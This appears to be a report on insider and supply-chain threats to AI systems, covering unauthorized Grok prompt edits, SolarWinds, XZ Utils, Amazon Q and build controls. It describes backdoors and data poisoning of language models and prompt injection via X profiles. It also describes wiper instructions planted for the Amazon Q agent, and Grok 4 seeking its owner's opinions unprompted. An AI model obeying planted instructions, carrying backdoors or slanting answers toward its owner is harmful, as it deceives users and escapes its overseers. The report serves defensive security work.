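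Banerjee and Aarne think a degraded model is fairly easy to detect, because it does badly on benchmarks and in monitoring. The Goku team noticed its failures immediately but, by the teammates' account, took months to learn that a person had caused them. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that attackers would invest heavily in degrading models while AI is not yet central to weapons or a race between states. That may be true of governments, but Tian had a much smaller motive and, if his account of his methods is right, needed only his ordinary access and a program written by a chatbot.

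The former teammates do accuse him of one deception that left a model working well. They say the image generator he gave colleagues to test every day was PixArt, an open-source model from elsewhere, rather than the VAR model he claimed to be training. Testers had noticed that city buildings kept appearing in the backgrounds of its pictures. The teammates later said this happened because the system secretly added the word "City" to every request. No technical evidence for the accusation is public. Colleagues could have checked which model they were testing if they had been able to compare its hash with one saved during training.

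A backdoor in a model is harder to notice than a failing run or a replaced model, and someone outside the company can plant one. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way to bypass R1's safety rules.

The amount of poisoned text can be very small. Souly and colleagues, whose 2025 experiments produced the figure of 250 malicious documents, found that the number needed hardly changed with model size, even though the largest models, with 13 billion parameters, were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million. An attacker may therefore not need to control any fixed share of the data, and a larger dataset may give less protection than one would expect.

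The main experiments behind this result planted only a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They did not show that 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code or serve a foreign government. The largest models tested were also much smaller than many current ones, so whether the same number would work on a frontier model is a guess. Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a company's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive later training.

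Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 frontier models in which larger models more quickly learned harmful behavior from small amounts of poisoned data. This supports their concern about scale, but learning a harmful behavior quickly is different from hiding it until a trigger appears. A secret loyalty would be harder still, because the model would have to recognize opportunities to help whoever it secretly served without a fixed trigger. At the time of writing, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models lacked the awareness and independence for this but might acquire them soon.

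Spot checks are unlikely to find so few documents. Suppose a dataset contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and inspectors read 10,000 chosen at random. Their chance of seeing even one poisoned document is about

10,000 × 250 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.25%

Even if they read a million documents, the chance would be only about 22%, and they would still have to recognize the document as harmful.

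Comparing files against an official public version, which exposed the altered PyTorch files, would not help much either, because a company's private training data has no such version. The company has to create its own reference by saving a hash of each approved dataset and recording who added or changed any part of it. If an employee later slips in 250 documents, the company can see that the data has changed and who changed it, even if no one can tell from reading the documents how they would affect the model. This would not help with poison that was already in the data when the company approved it.

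## Unauthorized changes to the instructions of xAI's Grok

Twice in 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the instructions of its chatbot, Grok, without permission. Both changes were to the system prompt, so they required no access to training data or weights. Grok answers questions in its own app and on the social network X, where anyone can tag it in a post and read the reply. The public quickly saw its strange answers, but xAI has revealed much less about what happened inside the company.

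### February and May 2025

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users noticed that its system prompt, which the company let them see, contained an instruction to disregard sources that accuse Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said on X that an employee had made the change believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

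The Decoder (2025), a German AI news site, adds that xAI's review reportedly missed the line before a larger update went live. If so, an employee acted alone and a reviewer failed to notice. Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system "working as it should". That is generous, since the change reached users and they were the ones who found the problem.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 and affected the version of Grok that replies on X. For several hours that day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, many people who tagged Grok received irrelevant passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely baseless claim about attacks on white farmers. Some had asked about the names of HBO's streaming service, a baseball player's salary or a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white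 genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI responded late on Thursday in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. It said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. It also admitted: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and track changes to them. It would also add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

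xAI has never disclosed who made the May change, how they got around the review, or why they did it. Its statement also left out the wording of the change and the time of the reversal. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025), an Associated Press report, says an employee made the change, but xAI wrote only that a modification "was made". Its promise of new checks on employees implies that staff were able to bypass review, without quite saying that one of them did. The topic was political, but that does not establish political belief as the motive, so the case adds nothing to the counts of why insiders act.

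Grok's own replies can't fill these gaps. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes replies citing xAI's instructions as the reason for Grok's behavior. After the company's statement, Grok produced a reply blaming "some rogue employee". A language model can often repeat text from its prompt, so its replies are weak evidence of what the prompt contained. Nothing suggests that Grok had access to xAI's internal records, so its replies are not evidence of who edited the prompt.

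### A system prompt is production code in effect

Production code is the software that serves real users, rather than a version engineers are still testing. A system prompt is similar in that it directly affects the answers real users get. When someone sends Grok a message, xAI's servers put the prompt in front of the message and pass the combined text to the model, which uses all of it to compute an answer. If an employee changes the prompt, the next answer can change for every user of that version of Grok, without any retraining.

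Companies have often reviewed prompts less strictly than software, perhaps because a prompt looks like an ordinary document. A bad line in a prompt does not crash the program, so tests that check only for crashes will pass. xAI, however, called its process "code review", which suggests that it officially treated prompts as code.

Reading a prompt is also a poor way to predict its effects. A better check is to run the new prompt on a set of test questions and look at the answers. If a fault affects a share q of ordinary questions, and the company tries n of them, its chance of seeing the fault at least once is

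1 − (1 − q)^n

If the May change affected 10% of questions, a 50-question test would expose it 99.5% of the time. The February change mattered only when someone asked about misinformation. If one question in 1,000 did so, the same test would expose the change only about 5% of the time, and a 95% chance would require roughly 3,000 questions. These shares are invented, but they show why a test set should include questions about subjects that someone might want to slant, and the company's owner should be the first of those subjects.

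MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, an article for engineers who run AI systems, recommends releasing prompts gradually and using measurements to decide when to restore the old version. If xAI had first sent the May prompt to 1% of users, most people would never have seen the answers about South Africa. Gradual release causes some delay, which could be a problem when a company needs to fix a dangerous prompt quickly. It also protects against an insider only if the system enforces it, because someone who can bypass review may be able to bypass gradual release as well.

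### The failure of July 2025

The next serious failure came less than two months after xAI announced its remedies. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and over the July 4 weekend xAI updated its public instructions, according to PolitiFact. In the new lines, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.

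At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, another update went live, and Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blamed a change to "an upstream code path", meaning software that runs before the model produces its answer. The change had restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and to be engaging.

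Those last two instructions look harmless. xAI's engineers identified the lines responsible only after removing parts of the prompt to see what changed. They concluded that the instructions had made Grok copy the views of the people it was answering, including hateful views. The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on July 8.

xAI did not call this change unauthorized, so by its account July was an accident. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that the prompt was the whole explanation, since a small edit would not push other companies' models into Nazism. That is a fair point about Grok's training, and it makes control of the prompt more important. The less a model's training restrains it, the more harm a single edited line can do.

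### Publishing the prompts

Publishing a prompt can reveal changes to it, and the prospect of exposure may deter some people from making them, though it cannot stop them. It also lets outsiders connect odd behavior to a particular line. Fortune (2025) reported that users accused Grok of a renewed shift to the right after the new instructions about media bias. Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" in one reply. Because xAI had published the instructions, readers could see a likely cause.

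A published prompt file does not prove which prompt is running. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the independent AI researcher Simon Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line xAI had blamed, about offending people who are politically correct, and did not find it. Before xAI gave its explanation, he had reasonably guessed from the public file that the newer lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims were the cause.

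Willison attributes the mismatch to xAI updating the public copy by hand, and recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. This would prevent accidental omissions. It would also make a secret change harder, because an insider would have to tamper with the publishing system as well as the prompt. With manual updates, someone who bypasses review can leave the old file on GitHub.

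Even an automatic copy could be incomplete. xAI stores the prompts as templates in Jinja, a language that lets other software fill in blanks and choose between passages when the program runs. The final text therefore depends on code outside the file, and July's fault was in such code. Outsiders can ask the model to repeat its prompt and compare the result with the published version, but this is unreliable. When a user tried it on Grok 4 Heavy, Grok's most expensive version, the model appeared to refuse. Willison later concluded that the apparent refusal might have been a display fault, and that a prompt another user extracted might have come from a web search.

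The company can make a much better comparison by hashing the approved prompt, as it would the weights, and continually checking it against the complete text its servers send to the model, except for the parts that should vary between users. In May, such a check could have raised an alarm within minutes. In July, it would have caught the old instructions only if it covered the complete text as well as the prompt file.

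Publication also creates a small risk, because GitHub users can propose edits to a public file. Reports that xAI briefly merged an outsider's edit into the repository remain unconfirmed. If staff only copied prompts from the live system to GitHub, such an edit would have made the public record wrong without changing Grok's answers. If the live system loaded its prompts from GitHub, the edit could have changed those answers. Servers should therefore never load their instructions from a public copy.

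Anthropic also publishes the prompts for its Claude app, and in 2026 Willison used an AI programming tool to turn them into a dated history of changes. Such a history is useful to anyone studying how a company steers its model, but its dates are publication dates, so its accuracy depends on the company publishing every change promptly.

### Extra checks and a monitoring team

Of xAI's three remedies, only the promise to stop employees from changing the prompt without review could prevent an unauthorized change. Its value depends on whether the servers reject a prompt that a second person has not approved. Another written rule would add little, because whoever made the May change had already broken one. xAI has not described the new checks in enough detail for outsiders to know whether the servers enforce them.

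Enforced review would probably have blocked the May change, unless the person had help or could switch the control off. It was less likely to have stopped the February change, which a reviewer reportedly missed. Reviewing the prompt file alone would not have prevented the July incident, because other code added the harmful lines. Review has to cover everything that can alter the instructions, including the code that assembles them and the settings that determine which version a user gets.

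The monitoring team could shorten an incident but not prevent one. xAI presented it as a backup for problems that automated systems miss. Round-the-clock monitoring made sense after a change at 3:15 a.m., when most of the company's California staff were presumably asleep. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees before allowing for holidays and illness, a small cost for a company of xAI's size.

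xAI said that it noticed the bad responses "on the morning of July 8", but the update stayed live until mid-afternoon. The company did not explain the delay. The monitors may have noticed late, or they may have noticed early and lacked the authority to act. A person on watch needs the authority to restore the last approved prompt or turn the chatbot off without first getting an executive's approval.

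Monitors also need a quick way to tell an altered prompt from an attack by users. In August 2026, people put statements accusing Musk of crimes and calling for his assassination in their X profiles, then got Grok to repeat them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* describes this as prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads. The attack required no inside access, but from Grok's posts alone it could have looked like more tampering by staff. An unchanged hash of the prompt would have suggested that users were responsible.

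### When the owner orders the change

All these controls depend on the people in charge wanting them to work. An executive may be able to order a change, approve it and excuse it from review. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can influence internal reviews and override security controls. They expect the temptation to misuse this power to grow if AI suddenly becomes much more capable, since a chief executive could then use a secretly loyal model to shape public opinion or policy. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what concentrated power can do without accountability. Those cases show that executives sometimes deceive the public on a large scale, though none involved altering an AI model. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about junior engineers, who have direct access to training systems and attract less attention.

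One could reply that owners are entitled to set policy. A newspaper owner can choose an editor who shares their politics, and a company can decide how its chatbot should discuss the news. Banerjee and Aarne partly agree, writing that human organizations have already blurred the distinction between editorial standards and enforced loyalty.

Musk has used this power extensively. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the Times tracked Grok's answers to 41 political questions and found that changes to the prompt had repeatedly moved them to the right, often after Musk had complained. The Decoder reports that by July 11, 2025, more than half the answers had shifted right, especially those on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left, so there are limits to what a prompt can change. These authorized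 edits probably affected more conversations than the single line the employee added in February.

Under Banerjee and Aarne's definition, a system has integrity only if it is free from "secret or unauthorized modifications". An owner can authorize a change and still keep it secret. A useful test of such changes is therefore whether the company records each one, including who ordered it and who waived any review, and tells users about it.

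The instructions that xAI published over the July 4 weekend largely pass this test, because people could read them, object and use another chatbot. The May change fails because the public still doesn't know its wording or its author. February's line about misinformation would have been a policy that users could criticize if Musk had ordered it and xAI had published it. If he had ordered it in secret, people asking Grok about misinformation would not have known that Grok was ignoring criticism of its owner.

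Publishing an instruction does not make it wise or fair. Newsday quotes one of the first prompts that xAI put on GitHub, which told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and called it a "mainstream" number. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that this may have been a side effect of the unauthorized change. The published line could also have contributed, even if it had passed review.

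The test is also hard to apply to changes outside the prompt. In April 2025, The Decoder found that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was the same. The site suspected additional training or some other hidden control. New search results or ordinary variation between answers could also explain the change, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was correct.

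A model may favor its owner without being told to. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company added an instruction to rely on "independent analysis" and published the edit on GitHub. Publication worked well in this case because anyone could see both the problem and the attempted repair.

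A record of executives' decisions is useful only if someone can act on it. A Washington Post investigation, summarized in Enikos.gr's *Grok*, reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025 and that management ignored internal warnings about sexual content. One former employee quoted in Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch* said Musk was trying to loosen Grok's limits because he regarded safety as censorship. These mostly anonymous accounts come from people who had left and do not concern the prompt changes of February or May, but they suggest that a reviewer at xAI would have found it hard to refuse the owner.

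The company, now part of SpaceX, calls itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). It could make refusal easier by automatically sending every waiver of review to a board member or outside auditor whom the requester cannot dismiss. Musk could still set Grok's politics, but someone outside his control would know if he changed its instructions.

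## Tampering with software builds at SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In July 2025, the instructions that made Grok praise Hitler came from code outside the prompt file that people could read. Similarly, reviewers of ordinary software read the source code, while customers run the program built from it. Someone who tampers with the build can therefore ship a malicious product without changing any reviewed code.

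Few people read compiled software, which consists of machine instructions. Build systems also often hold the keys for signing or publishing a product, and one altered build can reach every customer who updates. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) cites a 1984 lecture in which the computer scientist Ken Thompson warned, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". No company can write all its own code, so it has to decide which people and machines to trust.

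An altered build of an AI laboratory's serving software could do harm even if the approved weights were unchanged. The best evidence about such attacks comes from cases involving ordinary software.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, which large organizations use to manage their internal networks. Outsiders tampered with Orion. In April 2021 the US government officially attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*.

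How the intruders got in remains unknown. In May 2021 SolarWinds said they had likely exploited an undiscovered flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or tricked an employee. None of these routes involves a disloyal employee. The company also had trouble establishing when the attack began. In January 2021 it dated the first compromise of its development environment to September 4, 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). By May it had found that the intruders had access at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could add code to Orion.

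SolarWinds released the tampered versions of Orion between March and June 2020. It later found no changes in its source code repository, because the attackers had put a program on the build system that swapped in a malicious file while Orion was compiling. CrowdStrike, which helped investigate, describes in *SUNSPOT* how this program added the backdoor without arousing suspicion. Secmons' *SolarWinds Supply Chain Breach* notes that the update carried a valid digital signature and came through the usual channel, so customers trusted and installed it.

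Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds has an interest in a low estimate and based this one on a sample of network records, though it says the estimate agrees with those of the US government. The attackers were probably after particular targets, and the victims included government agencies and Fortune 500 companies. For a saboteur who wanted to disrupt as many organizations as possible, the 18,000 downloads would be a better measure of what one altered build can do.

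The security firm FireEye noticed the attack before SolarWinds did, after realizing that someone had breached FireEye's own systems. The disclosure came in December 2020, 14 months after the test. SC Media reports that SolarWinds had earlier received two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, appear to have been related to the attack.

An engineer who maintains a build system already has the access that these outsiders had to gain, and can test changes as part of the job. A capable insider may therefore be able to act faster than the months of exposure at SolarWinds suggest, though the length of that exposure does not indicate how often insiders would want to act.

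SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with different credentials for each, and compares the results. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of taking over any one environment, and the three chances are independent. The chance of taking over all three, and so producing three matching malicious copies, is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

The calculation fails if one employee administers all three environments, because that person already has access to all of them. A laboratory that copies this design should therefore divide the administrator accounts among different people as well as different machines.

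Other companies had reason to worry about their own builds. SolarWinds said in January 2021 that its build process was common throughout the software industry. The company had an interest in saying so, but the two cases that follow also involved release processes that many developers would have recognized.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two widely used versions of Linux, relied on XZ Utils. The project depended mainly on one volunteer, Lasse Collin.

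Someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless contribution on October 29, 2021. More followed, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) finds nothing wrong with the early ones even in retrospect. In April 2022, other accounts began complaining that Collin was too slow and urging him to hand over the project. Collin replied in June that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and added that the project was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later, one of the accounts sympathized about his health and again asked him to give up control. The accounts' email addresses appear almost nowhere else online, so the same attacker or group probably invented them.

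By the end of 2022, Jia Tan was a co-maintainer who could change the XZ Utils code directly, without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). Jia Tan first published a release in March 2023.

The attack began on February 23, 2024, almost 28 months after the first contribution. Jia Tan added harmful code to the public repository inside compressed test files, which a reviewer cannot read as text. The next day, Jia Tan published a new release whose package contained a build file that was not in the repository. When Linux developers built their own packages from this release, that file activated the hidden code, creating a backdoor that let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on an affected server without logging in.

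Andres Freund, a programmer, found the XZ Utils backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a test version of Debian were slow and used too much processor time. An attempt that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He had also seen unexplained errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he first suspected someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then discovered that the backdoor was in the project's official release. He warned Linux developers privately on March 28 and published his findings the next day, adding that he was not a security researcher.

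Freund found the backdoor less than five weeks after its release, when it had mostly reached only pre-release versions of Linux. He was lucky to find it, because a faster backdoor might have escaped his notice, and many people would have ignored the half-second delay it caused. The attacker may have been careless because another programmer had proposed a change to Linux that would have made the backdoor useless. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that this proposal hurried the attack, but no outsider knows whether it did.

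Jia Tan began as an outsider and became an insider with the same legitimate access as Collin. An AI laboratory could block this route more easily because it checks the identity of the people it hires, which open-source projects often do not do. But an employee whose identity has been checked could also do two years of good work before causing harm, as Jia Tan did.

Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that bribing an existing maintainer may be cheaper than spending years creating a false one, so projects should pay maintainers well enough to make them expensive to bribe. This is sensible, but higher pay would not have changed Jia Tan's intentions. Money might have helped more by giving Collin time to review the work or by paying a colleague to share it. A laboratory with only one engineer who understands its build system has a similar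 weakness, however much it pays that engineer.

### Amazon's Q coding assistant

The attack on Amazon Q, an AI programming assistant, was much quicker. In July 2025 an outsider altered the release of its extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The outsider added instructions for the assistant to wipe users' computers and delete their cloud resources, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

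Amazon's build service held a credential for the public code repository of the Amazon Q Developer extension. The credential had broader permissions than it needed. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, found that an outside contributor had obtained it and used it to add malicious code, which Amazon's system "automatically included in a release" (*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code*, 2025).

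Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the packaging script change to July 13 and the release to July 17. Amazon removed the change on July 18 and published a clean version early the next day, so the tampered version was the latest release for about 31 hours. AWS published its security notice on July 23, the day 404 Media broke the story.

A mistake in the malicious code stopped it from running, and AWS says no customer's system changed. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), but Amazon has not published how many people received the tampered version. The attacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done far more damage. If that is true, the attacker's restraint and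 the coding mistake both protected Amazon's customers.

The attacker also claimed to have received administrator credentials after submitting a proposed change in late June. Zenity Labs searched a public log of GitHub activity and found no interaction between the attacker's account and the repository that month. The attacker could have used another account, so the search does not disprove the claim, but AWS's explanation is better supported.

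An employee who manages a build system may use its credential as part of the job. Limiting what that credential can do therefore helps protect against insiders as well as outsiders. AWS recommends removing a build service's permission to change source code unless the service absolutely needs it.

### What five controls would have caught

The table covers five controls, including reproducible builds, in which independent builders check that the same source produces an identical file. The entries are judgments made in hindsight, on the assumption that a company applied each control properly.

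| Control | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | No: the source was clean | Unlikely: the harmful code was in unreadable test files | Yes, if nobody could skip it |
| Build review | Only if it covered the build machines | Yes, if it covered the extra build file | Yes: the packaging script had changed |
| Reproducible builds | Yes, if the second builder was clean | Only if builders started from the repository | No: the official source contained the change |
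| Signing | No | No | No |
| Logging | Possibly, with checks on the build machines | Mainly useful afterward | Yes, with an alert on the build credential |

Build review has to cover different things in each case. Amazon's altered script was in a public repository for four days before the release, and a required second approval could have stopped it. Three people reviewed the removal of the malicious change, which Zenity Labs found was unusual for that project, so Amazon apparently saw the value of more scrutiny afterward. The altered script took effect only in release builds, so ordinary test builds would have looked normal, which is why a company should test the exact file it plans to ship.

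At SolarWinds, a reviewer could have approved every build script and still missed the attackers' program, because it was running on the build machine. XZ's extra build file was easier to inspect, but its absence from the repository was easy to excuse because the project's releases normally included several legitimate files that were not in the repository. To see the alteration, a reviewer would have had to compare the file with its standard version.

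Reproducible builds would have exposed the XZ backdoor only if the builders had used the right source. Lins and colleagues note that if everyone starts from the same compromised package, reproducing the build "does not help". A build made from the public repository would have lacked the file that activated the backdoor. But of about 61 important Debian packages they examined, only 10 came directly from the archive that the code-hosting site generates automatically. For nine others, the researchers could not identify the code's exact origin.

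Restricting which files a build can read might have worked even if no one had spotted the altered file. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) tested a tool that warns when a build stage opens files it should not need. The researchers allowed XZ's compiling stage to read everything except the test files, and the tool flagged the two files that contained the malicious code. They chose this rule knowing how the attack had worked, so the test does not prove that developers would have chosen it beforehand. Still, the rule is simple and reasonable for most software, since a finished program rarely needs its test files.

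A company can also inspect the finished product. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which AI models summarized the differences between a clean compiled version of XZ and the malicious one, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 recognized the attack, but the smaller GPT-5 mini missed it when working from its own summaries. The XZ attack was already famous, so GPT-5 may have learned about it in training. Newer models are probably better at this, but a fair test would use an unpublished attack.

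A second reviewer must also be willing to doubt a trusted colleague. In July 2023, Jia Tan asked Google's free testing service for open-source software to stop testing XZ with a feature that the backdoor later needed. An automated system marked the request as ready because Jia Tan was a listed maintainer, and the service quickly accepted it. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their projects the service tests. An AI laboratory should not give a model's developers the same power over its safety tests.

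Logs were valuable after all three attacks, but an account name identifies a person only if someone has verified who is using it. XZ's public records show almost every step Jia Tan took but do not reveal who was using the account. After the Amazon Q attack, several items disappeared from GitHub, and Zenity Labs recovered the sequence of events from an independent archive. When researchers found a related weakness in other Amazon projects, AWS used its logs to establish that nobody else had exploited it. A laboratory would need similar records to show customers that a flaw in its pipeline had not already affected a release.

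### What a signature proves

A company signs a file with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the file came from the company, but a file that was malicious before the company signed it will also pass the check.

SolarWinds put a valid signature on a compromised file. In the XZ case, the attacker, Jia Tan, was a legitimate maintainer and published the malicious release with signature files. The engineer Anthony Liguori (2024) warned other developers that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key and could also have altered older releases. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* suggests that public logs of every signature would make covert backdoors harder to activate. Such logs would help an honest owner notice that someone had stolen a key. They would have been little use against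 Jia Tan, whose release would have appeared as an ordinary entry from an authorized maintainer.

A more detailed record does not solve the problem either. On May 11, 2026, attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free programming tools, according to InfoQ (2026). They got hostile code into TanStack's real release process without stealing its publishing password. The process then produced a valid provenance attestation, which is a signed record of the source, build system and steps that produced each package. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for these records, concluded that a signed artifact is "not necessarily a trustworthy one".

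SLSA, which has an interest in defending its standard, argues that a build system meeting its stricter requirements would have blocked this attack by keeping separate builds from contaminating each other. It concedes, however, that once hostile code is running inside a trusted build, no rule about the resulting attestation can make the software safe, because the attestation can be accurate even though the software is malicious. Both release runs that published the packages failed, so an alert for anything published by a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

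TanStack responded in part by letting only one maintainer change its code, according to the technology site devtake. This leaves outsiders fewer accounts to steal, but it also means trusting one person completely, which is what went wrong at XZ. A company worried about insiders should let fewer people propose a release and still require someone else to approve it.

Provenance records are more useful when attackers bypass the normal release process. The TanStack attack spread to the French AI company Mistral (2026), and malicious versions of its programming tools were available for about three hours. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) notes that one of these versions had no matching source change or release run in Mistral's repository. Users who required such a match could have rejected that version automatically.

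A signature also stops being proof of where software came from if someone steals the signing key. On March 31, 2026, the system that signed OpenAI's Mac apps ran a malicious version of Axios, a programming library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to a misconfigured workflow that accepted new versions of outside software too readily. The company thought the attackers had probably failed to take its signing certificate, but replaced it anyway because a thief could have used it to pass off hostile software as OpenAI's. It also checked the record of software that Apple had approved under that certificate and found nothing unexpected.

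Six weeks later, the TanStack attack infected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company was introducing protections that would have prevented this but had not yet installed them on those two machines. The code repositories the employees could reach contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac and iPhone apps. OpenAI found no misuse and replaced the certificates again. A disloyal employee with the same access would not have needed malware to reach the certificates. A laboratory should therefore keep signing keys out of its code repositories and let staff request a signature without handling the key.

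## How separation of duties, build review and audit logs work

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action among people so that no one can complete it alone. Letting staff request a signature without handling the key is a small example. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of payroll, where whoever authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A company can enforce the separation statically, by barring anyone from ever holding two conflicting roles, or dynamically, at the moment of use. Under the two-person rule, which is dynamic, any authorized engineer may propose a change and any other may approve it, so two colleagues can swap roles the next day.

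Unlike a debt check, this does not require the company to guess who will turn against it.

Google (2019) described a working system of this kind, Binary Authorization for Borg, as a way to reduce insider risk. Borg runs Google's software across its data centers, and Binary Authorization checks each program before Borg starts it. Google later put the main ideas into SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the open standard for the provenance records that TanStack's attackers obtained.

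### One change from author to server

Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory proposes that the serving software skip a safety filter for medical questions, saying that the filter blocks too many harmless ones. The proposal goes through the same steps whether that reason is genuine or the engineer wants a gap in the filter.

According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, most of the company's code sits in one central repository. At least one engineer other than the author has to approve each change, and the owners of the affected system have to agree to it. SLSA lists several ways a dishonest author might get around such a rule:

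- The author gets approval for a harmless version and then edits it. The repository should cancel an approval whenever the change is edited.
- The author submits a harmful edit together with another that undoes it. The reviewer sees no difference overall, but the harmful version stays in the history, where someone could later use it. Merging the pair as a single edit removes it.
- An administrator turns off the review rule, makes a change and turns the rule back on. Changing the rule should therefore take two people as well.
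- The team exempts documentation from review, and the author submits a malicious program named "help.md".

Once a colleague has approved the change, the build can start. Google runs its build service in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who start the builds, and prevents one build from affecting another. The service produces and signs the provenance attestation, which lists the program's hash and the source files, outside components and settings used to build it. The engineer can't forge this record because only the service can sign it.

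The next check comes when someone tries to run the program. Every Google service has a policy that specifies which code and settings may run under its name. Borg's central controller checks with Binary Authorization that the program meets this policy before issuing the certificate the program needs to identify itself to other services. By default, the code must come from the official repository, and its launch settings must also have been reviewed. If the engineer had built the program from a private copy of the code that lacked the filter, the attestation would accurately name that copy as the source, and Borg would not start the program even if the engineer had permission to deploy the service.

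Binary Authorization cannot determine whether skipping the filter is a good idea. If the engineer fooled the approver, the program will pass every later check, and its records will be accurate.

After deployment, Binary Authorization keeps an audit trail of the code and settings that each program used. At least once a day, it compares running programs with the current policies and alerts their owners to any mismatch. Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months. A laboratory may want to keep it longer, since Google took about 19 months to notice Linwei Ding's first uploads.

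Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs under Borg, which is good evidence that these checks can operate at the scale of an AI company. Google doesn't report how many harmful changes the checks have stopped, so its account is much weaker evidence of how often they stop an insider.

### SLSA's levels

SLSA rates the security of a company's builds and source code separately. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added the ratings for source code (SLSA, 2025). The table combines the levels defined on SLSA's *Build* and *Source* pages.

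| Level | Builds | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No requirements | No rating |
| 1 | A provenance record exists but is easy to forge | The company uses version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform signs the record | The system keeps a permanent history of who changed what |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps signing keys away from build steps | The system enforces the company's own rules on every change |
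| 4 | No such level yet | Two trusted people agree to every change |

SLSA expects build level 2 to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired, although evading it may still be easy. At level 3, an insider would have to exploit a flaw in the build platform, which SLSA considers beyond the ability of most attackers.

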